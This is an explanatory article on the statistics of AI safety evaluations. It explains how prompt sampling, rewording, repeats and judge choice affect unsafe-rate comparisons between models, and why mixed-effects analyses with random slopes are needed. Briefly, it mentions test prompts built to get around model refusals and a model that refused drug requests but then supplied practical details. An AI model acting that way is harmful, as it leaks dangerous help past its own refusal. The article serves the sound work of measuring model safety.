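# Generalizing AI safety evaluations beyond the prompts tested

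## What a safety evaluation samples and what its result is used to claim

A safety evaluation of a language model tests how the model responds to requests for something harmful, or to situations where it could do harm. The evaluator collects a set of test requests, sends them to the model and counts the unsafe responses. Developers publish these counts when they release a model, usually in a document called a system card.

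A safety evaluation uses a finite set of requests, often a few hundred, and few readers of the result care about those requests in particular. *Validity*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation from Stanford AIMS Lab, points out that people report a score because they expect it to generalize. They want to use it to justify releasing a model, rank developers, or certify a system. Whether the score supports these uses depends on what the evaluator sampled, which a small invented example can illustrate.

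### One small evaluation

Two models, A and B, receive the same 200 harmful requests, called prompts. Each model answers every prompt five times, because a language model picks its words partly at random and may refuse once and comply the next time. Each of the five answers is called a repeat. A judge then labels every answer safe or unsafe. The judge can be a person or a fixed rule, but *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) describes the typical judge as another language model following written instructions.

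Suppose the judge labels 60 of A's 1,000 answers unsafe, and 90 of B's. The unsafe rate, the share of answers labeled unsafe, is then 6% for A and 9% for B. A looks safer because its rate is 3 percentage points lower.

The evaluation samples requests, wordings, repeats and judges, whether or not anyone thought of it as sampling. The evaluator could have picked another 200 requests, with more about fraud and fewer about weapons, or worded each request curtly instead of politely without changing its meaning. Five new repeats would have produced slightly different counts. Another judge, or the same judge with reworded instructions, might have drawn the line between safe and unsafe somewhere else.

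The conditions surrounding the prompts also affect the result. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported an evaluation that used harmful requests from 16 policy areas in seven languages. Without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of the user's message), Fable 5.1 gave a harmless response 94.67% of the time (± 0.73), compared with 96.34% (± 0.16) for the earlier Claude Opus 5. With the system prompts of Anthropic's consumer website, Fable 5.1 scored higher, at 99.53% compared with 98.54% for Opus 5, so on these figures, which model is safer depends on where they are used.

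### What an ordinary error bar covers

The ± figures reported with many scores are usually based on the standard error, which is the typical distance between a measured rate and the rate that an unlimited supply of similar prompts would give. For a rate p on n prompts with one answer each, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), so an unsafe rate of 6% on 200 prompts has a standard error of about 1.7 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, here from 2.7% to 9.3%. If an evaluator repeatedly drew new samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

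Miller (2024) set out these formulas for tests of language models in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, and explicitly assumed that the questions were drawn at random from a much larger, unseen population. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such calculations, makes the same assumption. It reanalysed one public comparison of many models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

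The n in the formula counts prompts, so it is 200 here, even though model A gave 1,000 answers. Using 1,000 would shrink the standard error to 0.75 points, which is too small because five answers to the same prompt tend to resemble each other. If A always refuses some prompts and always complies with the rest, the four extra answers per prompt add no information, and the standard error is still 1.7 points. Miller recommends averaging the answers to each prompt and computing the standard error from the spread of the 200 averages. Related prompts can also make the standard error look too small. On a school mathematics test with the same questions in several languages, Miller found that the standard error was 1.88 times as large once the calculation accounted for this grouping. A set of harmful requests in seven translations would raise the same problem.

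So the ordinary error bar covers the choice of requests, together with the luck of the repeats. Miller's algebra separates the two. With K repeats per prompt, the squared standard error is

(variance between prompts + average variance between repeats / K) / n.

Repeating each prompt more times shrinks only the second term in the brackets, while adding prompts shrinks the whole expression. Each of the two variances is a variance component, the part of the variation in scores that comes from one source. If a model always complies with half the prompts and always refuses the other half, the component for prompts is large and the component for repeats is zero.

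Judges can also contribute variance components. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) is a tutorial that uses simulated data in which three language models rate how appropriate replies are. Differences between the replies account for 67.5% of the variance in the ratings, and disagreement among the three models about which replies are better accounts for 9.5%. The tutorial also includes a warning that components estimated from a handful of cases can be very imprecise. Its estimate for four versions of the rating instructions was 0.053, with a confidence interval from 0.016 to 0.996, because four examples give very little information about how much a whole population varies.

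Each request in the invented case had one wording, so the scatter between prompts includes some of the effect of phrasing, but not all of it. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, describe a test as drawing first a question and then a phrasing for it, and argue that test makers draw the phrasings in a correlated way. For example, one team may write all its prompts in the same style. A model that copes badly with that style then does worse across the whole test, and the scatter between prompts doesn't reveal the error because it affects all of them.

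Jo and Wilson checked this on eight tasks with seven small open models. In 38 of the 56 task-model combinations, the score on the original wordings differed systematically from the average over many rewordings, by up to 15 points. The tasks had right answers and the largest model had 7 billion parameters, so the differences may not be the same size for harmful requests and current systems. The argument about correlated phrasing still applies, because it concerns how people write tests.

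The ordinary error bar does not account for the judge's strictness, because the same judge grades every answer and a strict one raises every unsafe rate. Zhang had one judge model grade the same answers under twelve versions of its instructions, all with the same definition of harm. The unsafe rate of one model, DeepSeek V3, ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Zhang's confidence intervals cover the choice of requests but, as Zhang notes, leave out randomness in the judge and in the models' answers. Each model answered each request once, at the setting where it gives its most likely response, so the data do not include the variation that users see at other settings.

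### Safer on one prompt, less safe on another

When two models receive the same prompts, some of the variation between prompts cancels out. A prompt that both models fail equally often raises both failure rates without changing the difference between them. Miller therefore recommends computing the standard error from the models' differences on each prompt. In the invented case, if each model is consistent across repeats, the standard errors are 1.7 points for A and 2.0 for B. Treating the two results as unrelated gives the 3-point gap a standard error of 2.6 points. If the models' scores on individual prompts have a correlation of 0.5, the paired calculation reduces it to 1.9. The interval still runs from about −0.7 to 6.7 points, so A may have no advantage.

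Pairing cannot remove variation in the gap between the models from prompt to prompt. Suppose there are two more invented prompts. The first asks for an email that pretends to be from a bank and collects passwords. The second asks for a short story in which a burglar teaches an apprentice to defeat a home alarm. Each model answers each prompt 1,000 times.

| Prompt | Unsafe rate of A | Unsafe rate of B | A minus B |
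|---|---|---|---|
| Bank email | 0% | 30% | −30 points |
| Burglar story | 60% | 10% | +50 points |
| Average | 30% | 20% | +10 points |

A is safer than B on the email and less safe on the story. On average B is safer by 10 points, but only because the test has one prompt of each kind. With three prompts like the email for every one like the story, A's rate would be 15% and B's 25%, so A would be safer by 10 points even though neither model had changed.

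Statisticians call this pattern a model-by-prompt interaction, which means that the difference between two models varies from prompt to prompt. If B had been 10 points safer on both prompts, there would be no interaction, and B would be 10 points safer on any mixture of the two prompts.

Anthropic traces most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 without a system prompt to one topic, illegal substances. Fable 5.1 tended to refuse the explicit request but then give related practical details, presenting this as harm reduction. A test with fewer drug prompts would presumably have shown a smaller gap. The choice of judge probably contributed too, since Anthropic describes its grading as deliberately conservative and many of the flagged answers discouraged drug use.

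*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) estimates variance across whole benchmarks (published test sets) rather than single prompts. Across four benchmarks, the interaction between model and benchmark accounted for about 58.8% of the random variance. The calculation included only five models, so the exact share is not very reliable, but averaging the results into one safety score would hide a lot of variance.

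### Two questions a score can answer

The table can be used to compare A and B on these two prompts or on further prompts of the same kind. On these two prompts, with 1,000 repeats per model and prompt, the 10-point gap has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so B is safer beyond reasonable doubt. For further prompts, the only evidence is the two per-prompt differences, −30 and +50. These vary so much that the same 10-point gap has a standard error of 40 points, and more repeats of the same two prompts would not reduce it.

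The distinction has a standard vocabulary. A fixed effect is a factor whose tested levels are the only ones the conclusion is about: in a comparison of A with B, the model is a fixed effect, because nobody wants to conclude anything about a model C. A random effect is a factor whose tested levels stand for a larger population, so that their variation adds to the uncertainty: the prompt is a random effect if the email and the story stand for harmful requests in general. The data are identical either way, and the analyst decides which conclusion to aim at. (For a single model's score, NIST's *New Report* (2026), from the US standards institute, has the terms benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy.)

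A confidence interval that treats prompts as a random effect generalizes to more prompts from the same source, written and selected in the same way. In its chapter, Stanford AIMS Lab distinguishes this from generalizing further, to other wordings, other formats and the conditions of actual use, and notes that a tighter interval does not help with that.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) illustrates the gap between what an evaluation samples and what its result is used to claim. Its overview calls the model "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios" than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of the evidence is a set of difficult conversations that OpenAI built around cases its existing models did not yet handle ideally. OpenAI warns that error rates on this set do not represent average traffic.

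Selecting prompts this way can affect the comparison between models as well as each model's score. An evaluator who chose prompts on which model B had failed would get a set of bank emails and find model A far safer. OpenAI acknowledges this effect for a separate test in the same card, which uses prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. It expected the older models to score lower because the prompts were made to defeat earlier models. Astra may well be safer in general, but such a test is closer to a sample of requests that gave earlier models trouble than to a sample of everything a reader might understand by "higher-risk scenarios."

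### Five views

Researchers disagree about how to interpret results from a limited set of prompts. Some would treat the prompts as a random sample and widen the error bar to account for variation between them, an approach psychologists began urging in the 1960s for the words used in their experiments. It is unclear whether prompts that nobody drew at random can be treated this way. Others would limit the claim to the fixed test set, which makes sense if no one can say what population the prompts represent and a result about those prompts alone is still useful.

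Representative design uses test situations that mirror the ones in which the conclusion is to apply, so it requires knowing what those situations are and how often each occurs. Researchers can also study the differences between prompts and try to explain them by features such as topic or the presence of a fictional frame. This approach succeeds if those features predict where models will differ on untested prompts. Worst-case reporting replaces the average with a record of whether any tested wording of a request draws an unsafe response. Its usefulness depends on whether the harm to be prevented comes from ordinary users or from someone who will keep rewording a request until the model complies.

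## The case for treating prompts as a random sample

Psychologists who study language pick words for their experiments much as evaluators pick prompts. A researcher who wants to know whether people recognize nouns faster than verbs can't test every noun and verb in English, so she times volunteers on a few dozen and reports a result about nouns and verbs in general. In 1964 the psycholinguist Edmund Coleman pointed out that the standard analysis supported a conclusion only about the words tested. He wrote that many studies of verbal behavior "have little scientific point" if their conclusions are limited to the words they used (quoted in Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni, 2017, *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*).

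Herbert Clark made the argument famous in 1973 and named the mistake the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. An experimenter commits it when she generalizes beyond the words she tested, which requires treating them as a random effect, but analyzes them as a fixed effect.

### Two experimenters, opposite results

*Can We Count on LLMs?* (Ball, Chen and Herley, 2024) retells a thought experiment that Clark took up from Coleman. Suppose people handle nouns and verbs equally well, but one experimenter believes nouns are easier and another believes verbs are. Each draws some nouns and verbs at random and gives all their participants the same list. Without cheating or miscalculating, each finds a significant advantage for the kind of word they believed was easier. The first happened to draw easy nouns and the second easy verbs, and almost any group of participants would have found those words easy.

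An invented example illustrates how often this could happen. Suppose the time people need for a word has a standard deviation of 50 milliseconds across words, and each experimenter draws ten nouns and ten verbs. The random choice of words alone then gives the gap between a list's noun and verb averages a standard deviation of 50 × √(2/10), or about 22 milliseconds. Suppose also that each experimenter has enough participants to measure the gap on her own list with a standard error of 5 milliseconds.

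If the test uses only the scatter among participants, any gap beyond 9.8 milliseconds counts as significant. About two-thirds of such experiments would produce a gap that large, although the test is supposed to raise a false alarm only 5% of the time. More than a fifth of the time, the two experimenters would get significant results in opposite directions. Recruiting more people makes this worse. Four times as many participants would halve the standard error and raise the false alarm rate to 83%, because the experiment would measure the peculiarities of the same twenty words more precisely.

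### Why passing two tests is not enough

The standard analysis in Clark's day was a by-subject test. For each participant, the researcher averaged the noun times and the verb times separately, then took the difference. The researcher then compared the average difference with how much the differences varied among participants. For two conditions, the resulting statistic, F1, is the squared average difference divided by its squared standard error.

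A by-item test instead averages the results for each word across all participants, then compares the noun-verb difference with the variation among words to give a statistic called F2. With about two dozen participants and words, an F above about 4.3 is significant at the usual 5% level.

Running both the by-subject and by-item tests, and believing a result only if it passes both, does not solve the problem. Clark had already explained why, yet this was the normal convention in the decades after him, according to Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013) in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*. As Baguley (2012) explains in a blog post, *stimuli as fixed effect fallacy*, each test works from averages, which removes one of the two sources of variability. The by-subject test averages over the variation among words, and the by-item test averages over the variation among people.

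Suppose the nouns come out 30 milliseconds faster. Judged by the scatter among participants, this difference has a squared standard error of 150. Judged by the scatter among words, it has a squared standard error of 180. So

F1 = 30² / 150 = 6 and F2 = 30² / 180 = 5.

With 24 participants and 24 words, both results are significant, with p-values of about 0.02 and 0.04. But a repetition of the study would use new people and new words, so both kinds of luck are at work in the same 30 milliseconds. The squared standard errors have to be added:

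30² / (150 + 180) = 2.73.

That is well short of significance, with a p-value of about 0.11. Clark called this statistic min F′. A reader can compute it from the two published values without seeing the data, because the same sum can be written as

min F′ = F1 × F2 / (F1 + F2) = (6 × 5) / (6 + 5) = 2.73.

When F1 and F2 are equal, min F′ is half of either, so two results that barely reach significance at the 5% level are weak evidence when combined. Passing both tests makes it unlikely that the chance selection of participants alone, or of words alone, produced the difference, but the two together could still have produced it.

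Adding the two squared standard errors counts ordinary moment-to-moment noise in people's responses twice, because that noise contributes to both. A fuller statistic, F′, corrects for this with an extra term. Min F′ leaves out this term and is called "min" because it is the lowest value that F′ can take. As a result, it misses some real effects.

Clark also suggested drawing a new random sample of words for each participant, which requires no new statistic. Baguley explains that the variation among words then shows up in the differences between participants, so the ordinary by-subject test is correct.

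Psychologists adopted the argument more readily than the statistic. According to Barr and colleagues, the *Journal of Memory and Language* at one time expected authors to report min F′ but never required it to be significant. The choice of statistic could change the conclusion. In one case from Schuurman's (2011) seminar slides, an effect was significant by subjects, marginal by items and not significant by min F′ (p = 0.195). Schuurman also relays a reply to Clark, that carefully matching the word lists removes much of the bias.

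### How large the error is

In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson (1976) simulated experiments with no true effect and counted how often each test found one anyway. In extreme cases, F1 and F2 produced false alarms at least ten times as often as intended, which is at least half the time when the intended rate is 5%. Requiring both tests to be significant still produced more false alarms than intended. Min F′ was very conservative when words varied little, or when participants varied little in how they responded to the two conditions.

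Barr and colleagues repeated the exercise on a much larger scale, with 100,000 simulated experiments for each design and 24 participants in each experiment. In some designs each condition had its own items, as with nouns and verbs. In others every item appeared in both conditions. These are the shares of experiments that found an effect where none existed, at an intended rate of 5%:

| Rule for declaring an effect | Own items, 12 items | Own items, 24 items | Shared items, 12 items | Shared items, 24 items |
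|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 significant | 42.1% | 33.9% | 17.6% | 13.9% |
| F1 and F2 both significant | 6.3% | 7.7% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| min F′ significant | 4.4% | 4.5% | 2.7% | 3.1% |

Ignoring the items altogether is by far the worst policy. The two-test rule is logically flawed but did only moderately badly when averaged over the simulated conditions, although its errors grew with the number of items. When each condition had its own items (24 in all), min F′ detected a real simulated effect less often than the two-test rule did, 33% of the time compared with 40%.

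The argument also applies to stimuli other than words. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012), in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, pointed out that studies of prejudice show participants photographs of particular Black and white people, then draw conclusions about racial categories, and seldom account for which photographs were chosen. They reanalysed several well-known data sets and showed that leaving either participants or stimuli out of the analysis substantially biases the results.

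Their later review, *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (2017), adds the example of a trial that compares two treatments for depression. The therapists, like the patients, are a sample from a larger group, and an analysis that ignores this may credit a treatment with the skill of the few therapists who delivered it. The review attributes many failed replications in psychology to this kind of mistake. In a paper on tests of implicit attitudes, Wolsiefer, Westfall and Judd (2016) note that a result from an analysis that makes this mistake carries over to new participants only if they see exactly the same stimuli.

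Westfall and colleagues tried to find out how much this mattered in functional brain imaging, in which a scanner records brain activity while people do things such as look at faces or read words. They sampled 100 experiments from 94 papers. In 63 of them (95% interval 53 to 72%), the researchers had used several stimuli that plainly stood for a wider set. Westfall and colleagues knew of no original imaging study that had treated both participants and stimuli as random.

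A reanalysis of existing data used a model that let each stimulus have its own effect. It found that the standard analysis had inflated the test statistics by 50 to 200% in most of the data sets.

In one data set, 111 people looked at ten fearful faces, ten angry faces and three geometric shapes. The amygdala, a brain region involved in emotion, seemed to respond more to angry faces than to fearful ones, with an effect 3.3 times its standard error. When the analysis treated the stimuli as a random sample, that ratio fell to 0.7, so there was no longer a reliable difference. The ratio for the difference between faces and shapes fell from 26 to 2.8.

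The correction lowered the statistics less when a task used more stimuli. It lowered them by an average of 4% in a task that drew arithmetic problems from a pool of more than 7,000, and by 45% in a task where almost everyone heard the same six stories.

The same reanalysis shows that treating stimuli as a random sample can make even a very strong effect non-significant. Under the standard analysis, the fusiform face area, a region named for its response to faces, showed the strongest face effect in the brain, at 31 standard errors. Under the corrected analysis, the difference between faces and shapes was no longer significant. The region's response varied widely from face to face, and twenty faces and three shapes were too few to establish a general difference against that much variation. The sensible conclusion is that this experiment alone could not have established that the region responds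 to faces, however many people were scanned, though few neuroscientists would conclude that it doesn't respond to them.

### Conclusions wider than the statistics

Tal Yarkoni, who co-wrote the brain-imaging study, extended the argument in *The Generalizability Crisis* (2022). He claims that a verbal conclusion and the statistical model behind it must refer to roughly the same set of possible observations, and that in psychology they often don't. Besides stimuli, this applies to tasks, laboratories and ways of giving the instructions. Researchers mean their conclusions to hold across these too, but their models usually include none of them. Leaving out such a factor amounts to assuming that it makes no difference.

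Yarkoni's main example is a large replication project on "verbal overshadowing," the finding that people who describe a face in words are later worse at recognizing it. Many laboratories took part, but they all showed participants the same video. The project could therefore estimate the effect very precisely for that video, but not how much it varies from face to face, and so not how far it holds for faces in general.

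He suggests narrowing the conclusion or making the study more varied. Adam Bear and Jonathan Phillips objected in a commentary that random effects alone cannot make up for stimuli that were not sampled at random.

The claim "model A is safer than model B" is open to the same criticism. Most readers will take it to cover other wordings, judges and system prompts, but the ordinary error bar doesn't account for variation in any of these. By Yarkoni's reasoning, an evaluator who makes this claim after using a single judge is assuming that a different judge would not have changed the result.

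### From words to prompts

The psychologists' argument can't be applied directly to language models, because the parts don't match one for one. An example that Barr and colleagues use to introduce their paper is a better guide than the nouns and verbs. A pet-food maker wants to know which of two recipes cats prefer. Every day for 28 days, a tester gives a cat one recipe in the morning and the other in the evening. That makes 56 meals, but only seven cats took part, each on four days, so the test provides less evidence than it first appears to.

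In a comparison of two language models, the models correspond to the recipes, because the evaluator chose them specifically. The prompts correspond to the cats, because both models receive each prompt and the evaluator hopes the result will hold for prompts she did not use. Repeated runs of a prompt correspond to the meals, and differences in which recipe the cats prefer correspond to the model-by-prompt interaction.

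This leaves nothing in the evaluation that corresponds to the participants. Running each prompt five times is more like asking one person the same question five times than like asking five people. A participant brings the same habits to every word on the list, so a slow reader is slow throughout, whereas the third repeat on one prompt shares only the model with the third repeat on another.

The formula for the standard error shows what changes. In an experiment where p participants all respond to n stimuli in both conditions, the squared standard error of the difference is roughly

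(variance between participants / p) + (variance between stimuli / n) + (remaining noise / pn),

where the variances describe how much the difference between conditions varies. Adding participants does nothing to the middle term. For two named models, the term for participants disappears. Prompts take the place of the stimuli and repeats supply the remaining noise, which gives Miller's formula again, applied to the difference between the models. With only one random factor left to generalize over, min F′ has no work to do. The right test is the by-item test, run on the difference between the models on each prompt.

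In safety evaluations, the counterpart of Clark's fallacy is to use the number of answers as the sample size instead of the number of prompts. In the hypothetical evaluation of 200 prompts, this would cut the standard error of the 3-point gap from 1.9 points to 1.2 and make the gap look statistically significant.

The usual error bar on a benchmark already accounts for variation between prompts, whereas the usual analysis in psychology ignored variation between stimuli. Clark's warning therefore applies mainly to tests that repeat a handful of scenarios thousands of times, and to whatever the evaluator held constant, such as the wording or the judge.

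Some questions about language models raise the original problem in full. If a researcher asks whether open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, comply with harmful requests more often than closed ones, the tested models are a sample of their kind, as the participants were. The analysis then has to allow for sampling of both models and prompts. Judges are also a sample when several grade the same answers and the result should hold for other judges. A researcher who asks whether fictional requests lead one model astray more easily than direct ones faces the same problem as in the comparison of nouns and verbs, because each condition has its own prompts and a few unusually effective stories could produce the whole difference.

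The case also depends on what "random" means. Hardly anyone draws prompts by lottery, and psychologists don't choose the faces or words in their experiments that way either. Westfall and colleagues consider a factor random if other stimuli could have served the purpose equally well, however carefully the researcher selected the ones she used. A factor is fixed if the tested cases exhaust the possibilities, as in a study of single-digit numbers that uses all ten. By that definition, a developer whose policy lists 16 kinds of harm, and who tests all 16, can treat the kinds of harm as fixed, but the requests within each kind remain a sample. An analyst can use this definition to decide when prompts stand for others, but it doesn't guarantee that the untested prompts resemble the tested ones.

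Baguley, who is sympathetic to Clark, lists cases in which researchers don't need to treat the stimuli as random. They may care only about the stimuli they tested. The stimuli may be practically identical, like bars of the same brand of chocolate. Or a single stimulus may be enough to refute a claim that something always happens. One prompt that reliably gets a model to explain how to make a nerve agent refutes the claim that the model never does so.

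### An early application: GPT-4 and lists of fruit

In September 2024, Ball and colleagues at Microsoft Research applied Clark's argument to language models. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4 simple tasks with one correct answer, such as counting how often "mango" occurs in a list of mangoes and peaches. Since a computer can generate such lists without limit, this is a rare case where the test items really were a random sample from a known population.

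They then changed details that ought not to matter to anyone who can count. In the basic version the question came before the list. They also tried putting the list first, replacing the words with "airedale" and "aspidistra," and making mangoes turn up 70% of the time instead of half the time. Each figure is the share of correct answers in 500 trials:

| List length | Basic version | List first | Other words | 70% mangoes |
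|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89.0% | 96.6% | 91.2% | 70.2% |
| 15 | 61.2% | 88.6% | 53.6% | 31.8% |
| 20 | 48.2% | 76.2% | 29.6% | 30.8% |
| 30 | 12.4% | 43.6% | 7.4% | 19.0% |
| 40 | 12.6% | 21.0% | 7.6% | 17.6% |

With 500 trials, the usual 95% margin of error is at most 4.4 points either way, but moving the list to the front of the prompt raised the score on 20-item lists by 28 points. The effects were also hard to predict. Including more mangoes in the lists lowered accuracy on shorter lists and raised it on longer ones. Attaching a person's name to each number cut accuracy from 88% to 15% when the task was to sort 21 numbers, but raised it from 36% to 66% when the task was to find the median.

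The paper concentrates on GPT-4, but its appendix repeats the counting task with three other models, and the results show that a comparison between models can depend on wording. On 15-item lists, one of the other models matched GPT-4 in the basic version of the prompt (61.8% to 61.2%), but GPT-4 led by 33 points when the list came first. An evaluator who tried only the basic version would have reported a tie with a reasonable error bar, and testing more random lists would not have corrected that result.

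These results no longer describe what language models can do. GPT-4 is several generations old, and the prompts asked for an immediate answer without any working. Ball and colleagues also chose tasks they thought might be especially hard for such models, because every word in the list matters. Both the size and the direction of the effects are weak evidence of how a current model responds to harmful requests.

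Their statistical argument has held up better. They argue that the usual margin of error is only a lower bound, because it assumes that scores vary only with the choice of list. They say anyone who leaves out other sources of variation should have to justify doing so, and they warn against trusting intuitions about what shouldn't matter, since those come from experience with people. They could not say how much wider the margin should be, and two wordings are too few to estimate this. Ball and colleagues suggest generating many rewordings automatically, measuring how much scores vary between them, and adding that variance to the margin.

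## How a mixed-effects analysis compares two models

Ball and colleagues suggested measuring another source of variation and adding it to the margin. This is the basic idea of a mixed-effects model, a regression that contains both fixed and random effects. Psychologists now widely use such regressions instead of min F′ and the two separate tests. *Mixed-effects modeling with crossed random effects for subjects and items* (Baayen, Davidson and Bates, 2008) introduced psycholinguists to a single regression that treats both participants and items as random. In a comparison of two named language models, only the prompts need to be treated as random, so an evaluator can work through the method by hand.

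### The parts of a score

If an unsafe answer scores 1 and a safe answer scores 0, a model's average score is its unsafe rate. The analysis splits every score into five parts:

score = overall mean + model + prompt + model-by-prompt + repeat noise.

Suppose model A has an unsafe rate of 12% across a population of prompts and model B has a rate of 9%. The overall mean is 10.5%, and the model part is +1.5 points for A and −1.5 points for B. Suppose also that one prompt raises the two models' average rate by 20 points. The overall mean, model part and prompt part together predict a rate of 32% for A and 29% for B on that prompt. If A's actual long-run rate on it is 28% and B's is 33%, the model-by-prompt part is −4 points for A and +4 points for B. Repeat noise is the difference between a single answer, which scores either 0 or 100%, and the model's long-run rate on the prompt. For A on this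 prompt, it is +72 points when the answer is unsafe and −28 points when it is safe.

The model part is a fixed effect, and the prompt and model-by-prompt parts are random effects. The regression needs to estimate only one number for the whole group of prompts, the standard deviation of their effects, rather than a separate value for each prompt. *Statistics in Psycholinguistics* (Baayen, 2004) explains the same point for participants.

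### The variance of a difference

Models A and B answer the same J prompts, K times each. For each prompt, the analysis subtracts B's average score from A's. The overall mean and the prompt part are the same in both averages, so they cancel. On the prompt described above, the 20 points of shared difficulty cancel, and the true difference is −5 points, with +3 from the model part and −8 from the model-by-prompt part.

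The 3 points are the same for every prompt, so they contribute no variance. The model-by-prompt part changes from prompt to prompt. Call the variance of the true per-prompt differences s_d². Repeat noise also changes from one run to the next. Call its variance s_w², adding together the average within-prompt variances of A and B. Each model's score on a prompt is an average of K answers, which divides the noise variance by K. The measured difference on one prompt therefore has a variance of s_d² + s_w²/K. Averaging over J independently chosen prompts divides everything by J:

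variance of the difference = s_d² / J + s_w² / (JK).

Miller arrives at the same expression with different symbols, and lets the evaluator use a different number of repeats for each model.

### An example with 50 prompts

In this invented test, A and B each answer 50 prompts 20 times. A gives 120 unsafe answers out of 1,000 (12%) and B gives 90 (9%). The true per-prompt differences have a variance s_d² of 0.0274, which is a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points. The summed within-prompt variance s_w² is 0.10.

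An evaluator who pools the answers treats them as 1,000 independent observations per model. The standard error of the 3-point gap is then

√(0.12 × 0.88 / 1,000 + 0.09 × 0.91 / 1,000) = 0.0137, or 1.37 points,

with a p-value of about 0.03. B looks significantly safer.

The prompt-level analysis gives

√(0.0274 / 50 + 0.10 / 1,000) = √(0.000548 + 0.000100) = 0.0255, or 2.55 points.

The p-value is about 0.24 and the 95% interval runs from −2.1 to 8.1 points, so the same answers no longer show which model is safer on prompts of this kind.

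The evaluator can get this result without knowing s_d² and s_w². She can calculate the difference for each of the 50 prompts, find that these differences have a standard deviation of 18 points, and divide 18 by √50 to get 2.55.

The variances of single answers from A and B add up to 0.1875. Of this, 0.10 is repeat noise, which pooling rightly divides by 1,000. The other 0.0875 comes from differences between prompts, and pooling wrongly divides that by 1,000 too, although there are only 50 prompts. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls the repeat noise "prediction noise" and the differences between prompts "data noise". According to the paper, prediction noise has been neglected because older systems such as classifiers could usually give their best prediction directly, so there was no such noise to measure.

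Giving both models the same prompts makes the comparison more precise. If A and B had each answered a different set of 50, all of the 0.0875 would count toward the standard error, which would be 4.3 points. With shared prompts, 0.0601 of it cancels because A and B tend to fail on the same requests, leaving 0.0274, which is s_d².

### Random intercepts and random slopes

An evaluator who fits a mixed-effects regression to these data has to choose which random effects to include, and the wrong choice can give her the wrong answer. A random intercept lets each prompt raise or lower both models' rates by the same amount, which is the prompt part of the score. A random slope lets the gap between the models vary from prompt to prompt, which is the model-by-prompt part. In lme4, a widely used package for the statistical language R, `(1 | prompt)` requests the intercept alone and `(1 + model | prompt)`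 requests both. A reader can often find the choice in a paper's methods section.

When each prompt is run repeatedly, a random intercept for each prompt isn't enough. The intercept captures the shift a prompt causes in both models' scores, but that shift cancels when B's score is subtracted from A's, so it adds nothing to the uncertainty of the gap. The regression has no term for how the gap varies between prompts, so it treats that variation as repeat noise and divides it by 1,000. In the example, this gives a standard error of 1.07 points and a p-value of 0.005. This understates the uncertainty even more than pooling does, because pooling leaves the variation between prompts in the error term.

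| Analysis of the same 2,000 answers | Standard error of the gap | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| All answers pooled | 1.37 points | 0.03 |
| Random intercept for prompts | 1.07 points | 0.005 |
| Random intercept and slope for prompts | 2.55 points | 0.24 |
| Claim limited to these 50 prompts | 1.00 point | 0.003 |

The last row concerns only the tested prompts, so it leaves out s_d². The intercept-only result is close to that row, so an evaluator who reports it has more or less answered the question about the tested prompts, although the phrase "prompts as a random effect" suggests that she has generalized beyond them.

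If A and B were equally safe across the population, and the variances stayed the same, pooling would show a significant difference in about 29% of such tests and the intercept-only regression in about 41%. Ignoring the variation between items would therefore produce fewer false positives than including it only as an intercept. Barr and colleagues got similar figures from their simulated experiments. When every item appeared in both conditions, regressions with intercepts but no slopes gave false positives 44% of the time with 12 items and 50% with 24. The rate was about 6% for regressions with the maximal random effects, meaning every intercept and slope that the design calls for.

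The mistake was common when Barr and colleagues checked 150 articles in a leading journal on memory and language. Of the 20 that used mixed-effects regressions, six used only random intercepts and gave no reason, six didn't describe their random effects, and three used the maximal set. *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (Frossard and Renaud, 2020) describes a study of make-up and hormone levels whose authors retracted it solely because they had used random intercepts where the data called for a more complex structure.

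According to Barr and colleagues, a prompt needs an intercept if it contributes more than one observation. It also needs a slope if it contributes more than one observation per condition, which here means more than one answer from each model.

The intercept is sufficient when there is one answer per model and prompt. Each difference then contains one draw of the model-by-prompt part and one draw of repeat noise, so the two cannot be separated. The regression combines them in its error term and correctly divides the total by the number of prompts, which gives the same result as a paired test on the per-prompt differences. In the example, a single repeat would give a standard error of √((0.0274 + 0.10) / 50), or about 5 points, with either method. Averaging the 20 repeats for each model and prompt before the analysis reduces the data to this simple case.

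*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compares human and AI reviews of scientific papers by having experts judge each point the reviewers made. When the researchers compared a top-rated human reviewer with GPT-5.2 on correctness, a paired analysis of whole papers gave p = 0.046, while a logistic regression with a random intercept for each paper gave p < 0.001. They attribute the smaller p-value to the greater statistical power of analyzing individual points. But it would also shrink if the regression left out a random slope, which lets the difference between the reviewers vary from paper to paper. The smaller p-value isn't trustworthy until someone has run the regression with that slope.

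*What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) compares several conditions using repeated prompts from SafetyBench and a test of social bias, but the analysis it describes has only a random intercept for each prompt and no random slopes. If some prompts are more sensitive to the conditions than others, the paper's intervals are too narrow for claims about new prompts.

The problem can also arise a level above the prompt. *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026) compares versions of Google's Gemini on 428 items in nine subtests, with an intercept for each item and each subtest. Every version answers many items in each subtest, so a claim about other kinds of subtest would also need a slope for each subtest, though a claim about only these nine would not.

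### What a slope costs

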